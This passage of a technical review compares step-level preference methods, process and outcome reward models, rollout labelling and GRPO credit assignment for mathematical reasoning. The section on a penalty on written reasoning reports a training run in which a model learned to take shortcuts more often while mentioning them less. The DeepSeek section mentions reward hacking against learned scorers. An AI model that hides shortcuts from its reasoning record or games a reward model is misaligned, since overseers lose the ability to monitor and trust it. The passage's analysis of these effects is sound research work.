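Here rᵢ is the step's score, between 0 and 1, and γ controls how much the scores matter. The sign is plus for the preferred solution, so that good steps get more weight, and minus for the rejected one, so that bad steps get more weight.

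To train the process reward model, Xu and colleagues sample 32 solutions to each problem and give every step its solution's label, right or wrong, as in training an outcome reward model. Nobody judges the individual steps, so a step's score can reflect only how often such steps lead to a correct solution.

The score tracks the chance of success, so it identifies the steps that decide the outcome, which aren't necessarily false. In one of their examples, a problem asks how much Mike spent on car parts and mentions three CDs that he decided not to buy. One solution correctly states that the CDs he didn't buy cost 3 × $4.58 = $13.74. That step scores 0.30, and the solution then wrongly adds the $13.74 to the total. A second solution makes the same calculation but describes the result as what he would have spent. That step scores 0.74, and the solution doesn't add the $13.74 to the total.

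Xu and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on MATH and GSM8K, in that order.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 / 77.7 | 24.8 / 70.7 | 28.9 / 79.6 | 30.5 / 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 32.6 / 78.5 | 23.4 / 62.3 | 31.8 / 80.1 | 35.0 / 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, fine-tuned | 51.7 / 86.4 | 51.7 / 87.3 | 52.9 / 86.6 | 53.2 / 87.9 |
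| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 53.9 / 88.3 | 20.0 / 27.3 | 54.9 / 88.4 | 55.4 / 89.3 |

The gain over DPO in the last row is large mainly because DPO made the model much worse. Lai and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, and their DPO run slightly improved it. The two papers' DPO baselines differ by about 35 points on MATH, many times more than either paper's method gained over the starting model. Different settings may explain part of this gap. Lai and colleagues used a β of 0.4 for their 7-billion-parameter Step-DPO models, while Xu and colleagues used 0.05, which ties the policy much more loosely to the reference model. The comparison with Step-DPO is more informative. Full-Step-DPO beat it by 0.3 to 3.2 points on MATH and 0.9 to 1.9 on GSM8K.

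The weights are also too even to explain much. Xu and colleagues set γ to 0.5, so a step can weigh at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as much as another step in the same solution. If the three lines of the wrong divisor solution score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, their weights are 0.27, 0.36 and 0.36, and the correct first line still receives over a quarter of the downward push.

Most of the difference from DPO probably comes from making the weights in each solution add up to 1, rather than from the scores. DPO gives every step a weight of 1, which lets a long rejected solution outweigh a short preferred one. Xu and colleagues did find that accuracy peaked at an intermediate γ, which suggests that the scores help somewhat.

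### GPO

Rollouts can also locate the step to train on. *GPO* (Guided Pivotal Optimization; Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) splits each solution into at most 15 steps and runs four rollouts after each one. The critical step is the one with the largest advantage, meaning the largest rise in success probability from the step before, regardless of where the first error occurs. GPO keeps the solution up to and including that step and samples new continuations from there. For DPO, it pairs a successful continuation with a failed one.

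Yu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. In the ordinary DPO runs, they paired right and wrong solutions sampled from the start of each problem.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Before | DPO | GPO with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 3,250 | 59.97 | 63.20 | 64.25 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 71.60 | 82.40 | 86.80 |
| GSM8K | 1,320 | 86.50 | 86.05 | 88.48 |
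| MMLU (academic subjects) | 14,042 | 54.09 | 57.08 | 58.93 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 2,407 | 38.80 | 48.28 | 51.93 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 13.33 | 20.00 | 26.67 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.67 | 20.00 | 26.67 |

GPO solved only two more problems than DPO on each of the two AIME tests, but it outperformed DPO on all the larger tests. It also improved four other training methods on every benchmark.

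Yu and colleagues tested restarting from a random step instead of the critical one, a control that the other step-level papers lack. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, accuracy on MATH500 was 87.9% from critical steps and 79.9% from random ones, barely above the 79.6% for plain PPO. This comparison is the strongest evidence among these methods that it matters where training restarts.

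Surprisingly, four rollouts per step are enough. If the true success probability stayed at 0.5 throughout a solution, an estimate from four rollouts would still rise by 0.5 or more from one step to the next about one time in seven. A 15-step solution would therefore contain about two such rises by chance. More rollouts did improve the results, up to about 12 per step.

One explanation is that GPO selects useful starting points rather than decisive steps. The measured success rate can rise sharply at a step only if several rollouts from there succeed, so the model can usually still reach the answer from the critical step. From a random step in a failing solution, nearly every attempt may fail, which would leave the model little to learn from. Restarting from random steps with the same success probability as the critical steps would test this.

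Two other results suggest that the critical step doesn't have to be located precisely. On a set of long problems, GPO still scored 36.0% against 29.0% for DPO when Yu and colleagues grouped every 15 lines of reasoning into one step. They also showed 50 students five wrong solutions and asked which of four steps was most critical to the failure. Depending on the problem, 44% to 88% chose the same step as GPO, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But in the problem with the highest agreement, that step contains the miscount that makes the answer wrong. GPO defines the critical step as the one where the model's chances of success improve most, so either the rollouts were misleading or the model often corrected the mistake afterwards.

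Step-level pairs can also come from many other sources. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists tree search, language models that judge each step, and interventions that test whether changing a step repairs the outcome. *Step-Controlled DPO* instead generates rejected solutions that start to go wrong at a chosen step, so the error's location is known from the start.

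### Token weights from two contrasting models

If nobody has marked the steps, the preference data itself can provide a rough estimate of which tokens matter. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, compare a model that favours preferred answers, π₊, with one that favours rejected answers, π₋. In the most effective version, they train π₊ with DPO on the data and π₋ with DPO on the same data with the labels swapped. Each token then gets the weight

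wₜ = exp( μ × clip( log [π₊(yₜ)/π₋(yₜ)], −0.5, 1.5 ) )

Clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. μ is 1 in the preferred answer and −1 in the rejected one. The weight multiplies the token's implicit reward in the DPO loss. A further correction term makes little difference.

Suppose π₊ assigns the 3 in the factorisation six times the probability that π₋ does, and assigns the first 7 one-sixth the probability. Both logarithms fall outside the limits, so the 3 gets the highest possible weight for a preferred token, 4.48, and the 7 gets the highest for a rejected token, 1.65. The method therefore pushes good tokens up harder than it pushes bad ones down, which should help against likelihood displacement whether or not it identifies the right tokens.

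Like cDPO's weights, these can put net upward pressure on the probability of tokens in an opening that both answers share. If π₊ assigns such a token 1.35 times the probability that π₋ does, its weight is 1.35 in the preferred answer and 0.74 in the rejected one, a difference of 0.61.

Liu and colleagues tested the method mainly on safety. They trained Llama-2-7B on the PKU-SafeRLHF data set, and a classifier then judged 96.7% of its answers to harmful requests safe, compared with 74.4% after ordinary DPO. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 98.7% and 81.2%. Setting all weights to 1 gave 74.9% for Llama, so the estimated weights produced nearly all of the gain.

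Random weights gave only 21%, but they are a poor control because Liu and colleagues drew them from the range −0.5 to 1.5. About a quarter were therefore negative and trained the model in the wrong direction. Shuffling the estimated weights among the tokens of each answer would have better tested whether their positions matter.

A refusal and a harmful answer usually differ in many words that make it clear which is which. An arithmetic error gives the two models less evidence, because the digit 7 can be wrong in one factorisation and right in another. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that TIS-DPO did about as well as DPO on GSM8K, scoring 34.4% against 34.9% with Mistral-7B and 75.1% against 74.2% with Llama-3-8B.

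### A preference model for each token

Nguyen and colleagues object that TIS-DPO still compares whole answers and only redistributes the result over tokens. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), assumes a separate preference at every position. It compares the t-th token of the preferred answer with the t-th token of the rejected one, each after its own preceding text, and training makes this ratio small:

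Rₜ = wₜ^β × exp(rₜ⁻ − rₜ⁺)

The implicit rewards of the two tokens are rₜ⁺ and rₜ⁻. The factor wₜ depends only on the text before them and accounts for one answer already being in a better position. One version estimates wₜ with a small added network, and the other computes it from how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The loss averages a function of Rₜ over positions, up to the length of the shorter answer.

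With the factorisation pair, DPO can reach a large total margin through changes in the ending, after which it barely trains the differing digit. TBPO gives the digit its own term and keeps training it until the digit's own margin is large. But each token in the ending also has its own term, so the training is not concentrated on the digit. For example, TBPO also trains the model to prefer the final 13 in the right solution to the final 13 in the wrong one. When two solutions are worded differently, it also compares tokens that only happen to share a position.

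Nguyen and colleagues prove that minimising their loss gives the best policy at every token, provided that preferences follow their model. That assumption fits near-identical pairs badly. In the proof, the probability that one answer is preferred to the other is the product of the probabilities at each position, and two identical tokens after identical text contribute a factor of one half. If two answers share their first 20 tokens, each therefore has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of being preferred, although one of them must be. The practical loss doesn't use this product.

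The better version for each model raised the average over six general benchmarks from DPO's 59.3 to 61.0 for Mistral-7B and from 66.2 to 70.5 for Llama-3-8B. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 34.9% to 39.3% for Mistral-7B and from 74.2% to 79.2% for Llama-3-8B. The training data consisted of general chat preferences, however, so the gains in arithmetic probably did not come from corrections of particular arithmetic errors.

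### Code, where a part can be tested

Judging one step of a written solution usually takes a person, a strong model or many rollouts, but a program can be tested in parts. Suppose a model solves the divisor problem with three functions, one that adds up divisors, one that factorises and one that adds distinct primes. Running each function on inputs with known outputs would show that only the factorising function fails. A developer could then apply the preference loss to that function alone and be fairly confident that the other two are correct.

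Tests miss errors that the chosen inputs don't trigger. When a function fails a test, 20 of its lines may be correct and only one wrong. Sometimes each function works on its own but two of them use different formats, so the fault can't be assigned to either one.

Fill-in-the-middle training can narrow the target further. The prompt contains the code before and after a gap, and the model writes only the missing part, so the two answers in a pair are two ways to fill the gap. This design is meant to avoid a side effect of ordinary DPO on complete programs, which also trains the model against the correct code that follows the bug. DPO makes the same code more likely after the fix, so the two effects can largely cancel, as with any shared ending. They cancel less when the bug changes the model's predictions for the code that follows, and moving that code into the prompt then removes a real side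 effect. The drawback is that the model is trained with the later code in its prompt, but in ordinary use it has to write the line before that code exists.

### What the comparisons held equal

| Comparison | Training pairs | What the newer method had in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO with DPO | Same number of examples, but steps instead of whole answers | GPT-4 or people to find the first error |
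| Full-Step-DPO with Step-DPO | Different pairs, up to 16 per problem | A process reward model and 32 solutions per problem |
| GPO with DPO | Same questions, different pairs | Rollouts that made data preparation take 1.8 times as long |
| TIS-DPO with DPO | Same pairs | Two more models trained with DPO |
| TBPO with DPO | Same preference data | A small network or an estimate of drift |

The comparisons for the two token-level methods were better controlled because each method used the same preference data as its baseline. But that data came from safety and chat, where few pairs differ by a single mistake. The three step-level methods used problems with checkable answers, many of them mathematical, but their preference pairs were different from those used by their baselines. A gain could therefore come from better examples, GPT-4's knowledge or the extra sampling.

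The methods also differ in how many tokens they train on. Step-DPO trains on one step of each solution, and the one-token pairs used for phi-4 and Cliff-DPO cover even less. Their good results show that training on the rest of the answer is often unnecessary, but not that the chosen tokens were the right ones. A small update may simply do less damage, and this explanation is a serious possibility when the DPO baseline can lose 34 points on MATH.

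Higher accuracy doesn't show whether a correction was localised. TAB-PO also outperformed DPO, and its extra term doesn't use the error's location. GPO's random-step control comes closer to testing this because it changes only the location, but it tests where to resume sampling, not which tokens caused the error.

The missing experiment would use one set of near-identical pairs for three runs, each training on the same number of tokens. The first run would train on the tokens at the error, the second on a stretch elsewhere after the first difference, and the third on a random selection. If accuracy on new problems rose equally in all three, the gain would have little to do with locating the error. If only the first run made the model less likely to repeat that kind of error on new problems, the location of the trained tokens would matter.

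## Process supervision compared with outcome supervision

Step-DPO and similar methods rest on the idea that a model learns more when its training shows which step went wrong. Two groups had already tested this idea by comparing process supervision with outcome supervision. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found about the same share of right answers with both. A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and many more labels, and found that process supervision worked clearly better.

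### Grade-school word problems

Uesato and colleagues trained two models on GSM8K from the same 70-billion-parameter base model. The outcome-based model started from a prompt with five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and learned from those that reached the right answer. The other model learned to imitate human solutions, which counts as process supervision because every step is a target. This requires hundreds of tokens of human writing per problem, compared with one to four for a final answer.

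They then trained reward models to choose among 96 solutions to each test problem. They trained the outcome reward model on final answers alone. The process reward model started as a copy of the outcome model and was trained on 1,560 more solutions with human step labels. Without a reward model, they chose the most common answer. The last column gives, among solutions with a correct final answer, the share in which raters found a wrong step.

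| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on the outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
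| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly answers that he uses 12 masks every two days, but its reasoning includes the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day". Changing a few words would fix the sentence. Feedback on the final answer can't prompt that fix, because it rewards this solution as much as a flawless one.

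Besides the type of feedback, the training data could also explain the gap between 19.8% and 11.4%, since only the imitating model was trained on thousands of human solutions. When Uesato and colleagues added reinforcement learning on final answers to that model, wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while faulty reasoning rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change well within the noise. Outcome feedback therefore did little measurable harm to a model that had already learned to reason in the human style.

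Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's predictions agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues collected far more step labels. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a harder data set, and people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They used neutral for ambiguous cases, such as a step that is valid but a poor suggestion. Many of the deciding tokens that phi-4's developers found would count as neutral.

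The resulting data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose wrong solutions that their current process reward model rated highly, because each was sure to contain a mistake the model had missed. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Only 14% of the solutions in the full data set end in a right answer, but 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

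In the test, each reward model picked one of 1,860 solutions that GPT-4 had written for each of 500 problems. The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying together its estimates that each step was correct, so one bad step was enough to give a solution a low score. For example, nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.1 give a score of 0.09, although their average is 0.90. The solutions it picked were correct for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 recent exam questions in science and mathematics, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the most common answer.

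The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a stricter comparison with much smaller models. They used the large process reward model instead of people to label solutions. One small reward model learned from its labels for each step, and another from its label for the whole solution, with the same solutions in both cases. A third learned from a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

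This is the best evidence so far that it helps to know where an error is, because only the detail of the feedback varied. But it applies to a reward model that chooses among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote those solutions.

Lightman and colleagues see no conflict between their results and those of Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind. In the Lightman data, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. The step labels did better only as their number grew.

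### Labels from rollouts

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human labels. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced human labelers with rollouts, in which a second model continues the solution from the end of each step, usually eight times. A "hard" label counts the step as good if any rollout reaches the right answer. A "soft" label is the estimated probability of reaching it from that step.

They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained process reward models on the hard labels. When choosing among 256 solutions to each MATH500 problem, the process reward models beat outcome reward models by 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on which model wrote the solutions. On the easier GSM8K, the advantage was 0.7 to 1.4 points.

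*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which made the labelling more efficient. Like the search used for phi-4, OmegaPRM repeatedly splits a solution in half, but it looks for the point where the success probability reaches zero. If any rollout from the middle of a wrong solution succeeds, it searches for the error in the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half.

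Luo and colleagues collected over 1.5 million step labels and raised Gemini Pro's score on MATH500 from 51% to 69.4%. The higher score comes from a vote among several solutions, with each vote weighted by the reward model, so the step labels account for only part of the gain.

The search assumes that rollouts never succeed after a wrong step and that at least one always succeeds after a correct step. Both assumptions can fail in the divisor problem.

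Suppose the model has written the false line 1092 = 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13, and that 20% of its continuations multiply the factors again, correct the mistake and reach the correct answer, 25. The chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the false line will probably get the hard label "good". If the model never recovers once it has written 2 + 7 + 13 = 22, the method then marks that line as the first error, even though its addition is correct.

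The opposite mistake is marking a correct step wrong because the steps after it are hard. If only 5% of continuations from a correct step succeed, there is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that all eight rollouts fail and the step is marked wrong.

| Rollouts | False line labelled good (20% recover) | Correct line labelled wrong (5% succeed) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 81% |
| 8 | 83% | 66% |
| 64 | Almost 100% | 4% |

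Using more rollouts makes correct steps less likely to be labelled bad, but false steps more likely to be labelled good. Shao and colleagues found some evidence of this when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Their hard labels were right for 86% of the steps with four rollouts and became less accurate with more, which they attributed to false steps being labelled good. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew, but training on them did not produce a better reward model.

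How often a model recovers from an error depends on how the rest of the solution uses it. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) applies this kind of labelling to a solution that gives 3 × 51,290 as 153,770 instead of 153,870, a one-digit error, and then copies the wrong product into its final sum. If every continuation did the same, every rollout would fail and the hard label would be right.

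### Comparing rollout labels with human labels

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team tested such labels directly. They trained 7-billion-parameter process reward models on labels from rollouts, from a large language model that judged each step, and from PRM800K's human annotators. The rollout and judge labels covered the same solutions.

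Each reward model was tested on choosing the best of eight solutions and on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on wrong solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Best of eight, average accuracy | ProcessBench, average | GSM8K problems | Omni-MATH problems (olympiad level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
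| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The three reward models ranked in opposite orders on the two tests, choosing solutions and finding errors. They differed little in choosing solutions, and none did better than taking the most common answer, which scored 66.2. They differed much more in finding errors, where the model trained on human labels did best on average with less than a third of the data. The model trained on rollout labels was the best at finding errors in easy problems and by far the worst in hard ones.

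Both kinds of mislabelling may have contributed. The model trained on Qwen's rollout labels accepted only 54% of the fully correct Omni-MATH solutions, as expected if many correct steps in hard problems had been labelled incorrect. A model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s own labels accepted 95% of those solutions but found only 4% of the errors, as expected if the labels were too lenient.

Zhang and colleagues give a more basic reason, which is that a rollout label estimates whether the model will reach the answer, whereas a process reward model should assess whether the step is correct. They combined rollouts with the judge by keeping only the solutions for which both methods put the first error in the same place, about 40% of the data. A model trained on this subset found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

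The two methods therefore disagreed on the location in about 60% of cases. Lin and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between critical tokens and the tokens that people marked as errors.

Zhang and colleagues also explain how a reward model can choose good answers while being poor at finding errors. Several published process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of the solutions they chose. These models had largely become outcome reward models. A test that counts only right answers can't detect this, and it penalises a reward model for rejecting a right answer reached through faulty reasoning.

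*SCAN* (2025) still names noise and heavy computation as the two main problems with these labels. Step verifiers can also be trained with formal verification tools instead of human labels, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes, but only if the tools can check the steps.

### DeepSeek's reasons for setting process rewards aside

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an influential reasoning model. It had learned largely through reinforcement learning with simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report, lists process reward models among the approaches that failed early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons:

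- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A model that scores steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the policy learns to earn high scores without reasoning better, and developers then have to keep retraining the scorer.

These lessons come from one project, not a controlled comparison, and they don't all apply to a one-digit error. A factorisation is a clear step that a calculator can check, whereas a long piece of reasoning contains many sentences that are neither true nor false, such as "Let me try another approach."

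Reward hacking is a risk with any learned scorer. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns of it in policies that train directly on step scores, and DeepSeek observed it with its reward model for helpfulness, which could favour answers that people would not prefer and so damage performance on complex reasoning.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* reports that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models for choosing among solutions but have a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning. This pattern fits the difference between the two uses. Using a reward model to pick one of 1,860 finished solutions doesn't change the model that wrote them, but in reinforcement learning every update moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

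### How much a final answer can reveal

Theorists disagree about whether step labels are ever necessary or only convenient. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) derives limits on what a learner can infer about a single step from outcomes. The paper models a process as a series of steps that ends in success or failure. Each next state depends only on the current one, and a fixed policy generates all the data. The learner sees every step but gets no labels for individual steps.

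Each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one. If at most a share η of the information survives each step, at most η^d survives d steps, so the number of solutions needed to judge a step grows exponentially with its distance from the end. Emadi calls the distance at which a data set stops being large enough the critical horizon. In simplified form, the paper's examples follow

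critical horizon = ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

Here n is the number of solutions, and Δ² measures how much difference the step makes when it happens. With 10,000 solutions and Δ² at 0.2, the horizon is 47 steps if η is 0.85 and 72 if η is 0.90. A label on an intermediate step restarts the count, so developers don't have to label every step. If information fades at a constant rate, evenly spaced labels are best.

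The blurring comes from wrong solutions that later recover, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 50 lines follow the factorisation and each introduces an error into 2% of the solutions that are still correct. If wrong solutions never recover, 36% of those with the right factorisation succeed and none of those with the wrong one do, so a few dozen solutions would be enough to detect the difference. If 5% of the wrong solutions recover at each line, the success rates become 72.2% and 69.5%, and it would take thousands of solutions to tell them apart.

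Outcomes provide little information about an early error that has little effect on them. This is a minor problem for a developer who cares only about final answers, but a larger one for a developer who wants correct reasoning.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) are more optimistic about outcome data. As Emadi summarises their result, learning from outcomes and learning from step labels are "polynomially equivalent" in standard settings, meaning that the extra data needed to learn from outcomes grows no faster than a power of the number of steps. The result requires good coverage, or bounded concentrability. Concentrability is the largest ratio, across situations, of how often a better policy would reach a situation to how often the policy that generated the data reached it.

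Emadi doesn't dispute this result but assumes that concentrability grows exponentially with length. That assumption is natural for text, because the situation at each token includes everything written so far, so the ratios between two policies' probabilities multiply from token to token. If a better policy is twice as likely as the current one to make the right choice at each of 20 points, it writes the ideal solution about a million times as often.

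Correcting a single token is much easier. If the correction only has to raise the probability of the 3 from 0.3 to 1, the corrected policy writes the right solution only 3.3 times as often. The model's own samples already cover the correction well, so the optimistic result gives some reason to expect that enough right and wrong final answers will teach the correction. If the right token starts with a probability of one in a million, the ratio is a million, and someone has to supply the token, as with the confident errors that rollouts miss.

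Neither theory fully explains the experiments. The human-labelled solutions in Uesato and colleagues' study averaged about six steps, and those in PRM800K have about 11 labelled steps, both far below a horizon of 47. The formula would explain the advantage of step labels in PRM800K only if information faded much faster, since the horizon is 11 steps when η is 0.5. More likely, outcome labels would also have worked with much more data. Polynomial equivalence still allows a large gap, and if the extra data grew with the square of the length, a 10-step solution would need 100 times as much.

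### A penalty on written reasoning

The experiments and theories above treat correct written steps as the goal. A reasoning model's written steps are also a record of what it is doing, and feedback can change that record without changing the behaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a case in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly) to a model's written reasoning.

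Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, the model used words related to shortcuts 61% less often, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

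The 61% figure measures how much the model talked about shortcuts, not how many it admitted to. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the features in the solutions. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model openly discussed 89 and did not mention 11. By the end there would be 126, with 80 discussed and 46 unmentioned. The number it admitted to would have fallen by only about 10%, while the number it did not mention would have quadrupled.

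In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning text, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that penalizing the text made the model stop mentioning them in the other run, although it comes from only two runs.

The result weakens Lightman and colleagues' argument that process supervision is inherently safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Uesato and colleagues were more cautious and pointed out that written reasoning need not match what happens inside the network.

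The problem is more serious when the model doesn't need the text to do the task. In the divisor problem, the last line adds up the primes found in the factorisation, so correcting a false factorisation usually changes the answer too. But a model can delete a sentence announcing a shortcut and still take the shortcut. Scoring a calculation is therefore safer than scoring a statement of intent, though a policy that loses reward for false factorisations could also learn to leave out the factorisation and write only the sum, which would make the next error harder to find.

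## Reinforcement learning and written corrections at the point of failure

Most reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards only the final answer, and GRPO spreads that reward evenly over every token. With enough attempts at a problem, the training signal for one decisive digit can still stand out from the signal for the tokens around it. If the model never writes the right digit, more attempts don't help, and the correct text has to come from another source.

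### Equal credit for every token

In the earlier group of eight attempts at the divisor problem, every token in a correct solution got an advantage of +1.73 and every token in a wrong one got −0.58. The false 7 therefore got the same penalty as the last line, 2 + 7 + 13 = 22, which adds correctly.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive this from the general theory of reinforcement learning. If the only reward comes at the end, the reward still to come is the same at every position in an answer. GRPO subtracts one average for the whole prompt from that reward, so the result is also the same at every position. They conclude that GRPO can distinguish good answers from bad ones, but not good tokens from bad ones within an answer.

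When answers score 1 or 0, the update for one problem reduces to a short formula. Let p be the share of right answers. Let ψ⁺ be the gradient of an answer's log-probability, averaged over the right answers, and ψ⁻ the same average over the wrong ones. If the update sums over tokens without dividing by each answer's length, then

update = √(p(1 − p)) × (ψ⁺ − ψ⁻)

This is the DPO gradient with group averages in place of one preferred and one rejected answer. If a group contained only the two near-identical factorisations, GRPO would push the model in the same direction as DPO does at the start of training, and the gradient terms from their shared opening would cancel.

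### When averaging finds the digit

In real groups, the model writes each solution independently, so the cancellation holds only on average. Suppose again that the model writes 3 with probability 0.3 and 7 with probability 0.6, and that it succeeds 90% of the time after a 3, 10% after a 7 and never after any other digit. The average score is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Over many attempts, the average advantage is (0.9 − 0.33)/0.47 = +1.21 for the 3, −0.49 for the 7 and zero for a line that every attempt contains.

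On average, GRPO credits each token with the change it makes to the success probability, which is also what resampling measures. The estimator that Mishra and colleagues start from is correct on average, so the equal credit they call a failure is a problem of noise.

The noise can be large. Suppose half the attempts write "so" at some point and half write "thus", and the choice makes no difference. With G attempts, the gap between the two words' average advantages has a standard error of 2/√G, which is 0.71 for 8 attempts and 0.25 for 64. The true gap between 3 and 7 is 1.70, which is larger than the typical noise from any one harmless choice. But a long solution contains hundreds of harmless choices, and their combined noise can outweigh the effect of the digit.

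Training on many problems removes some of this noise. The words "so" and "thus" appear in thousands of solutions, so the random changes to their probabilities mostly cancel out. The factorisation of 1092 may appear in only one problem, which the model might see just a few times during training. Averaging should therefore correct a common habit more easily than a particular fact.

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes how averaging can work within a single group. When several answers start with exactly the same text, that text in effect receives the average of their rewards. Suppose three of the eight attempts are identical up to and including the 3, then two succeed and the third makes an addition error. The 3 gets an average advantage of +0.96, even though one of the three solutions was penalised. Such shared openings were very common in the paper's experiments. But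 if the model words each attempt differently from the start, every token gets only its own answer's result.

Mishra and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on GSM8K and measured how varied the gradients within a group were. With groups of two, four or eight answers, the gradients had an effective rank of about 2, meaning they mostly lay along two independent directions. The model still learned faster with larger groups, which fits the averaging account, because extra answers can make an estimate more precise without adding new directions.

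More averaging doesn't help when every attempt fails, because all the advantages are then zero and the problem contributes nothing. At a success probability of 0.33, this happens to about 4% of groups of eight, but at 0.01 it happens to 92%. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) assembled a set of olympiad-level problems on which more than 80% of groups had no right answer at the start of training. A confident error causes the same trouble on an easy problem. If the model writes the 3 only once in a thousand attempts, a group of 64 will include it about 6% of the time.

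### When penalties reach correct answers

Tokens also share parameters, so a penalty on a wrong solution can lower the probability of a right one. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for this effect in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled eight answers to each question and kept only the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each of these, they made one GRPO update, measured how the log-probability of the right answers had changed, and reset the model before the next question.

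Some right answers barely gained probability, and with the DeepSeek model a substantial share became less likely. When the researchers repeated the test with the negative advantages set to zero, many of the gains became several times larger. Deng and colleagues call this milder form of likelihood displacement "lazy likelihood displacement".

The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly correct, or correct but in the wrong format. One question asks how many primes below 30 are odd. A wrong solution lists the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO also penalises the correct steps before that omission.

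Dropping the penalties altogether isn't the answer. In full training runs with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 41.1% with ordinary GRPO and 39.8% with positive advantages only. Deng and colleagues instead remove or reduce the penalty on selected tokens. They give each token in a wrong answer the score

s = Σ α × (h⁺ · h⁻)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the right answers, h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states from which the model predicts the two tokens, and α measures how similar its two prediction errors are. The formula extends the theory behind the CHES score. A high score marks a token whose penalty would do most harm to the right answers, and in the example about primes the high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

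This score keeps the coefficients that the CHES score drops, so it should handle the factorisation pair sensibly. It would leave the penalty on the 7, where α is negative, and could remove the penalty from shared tokens, where α is slightly positive.

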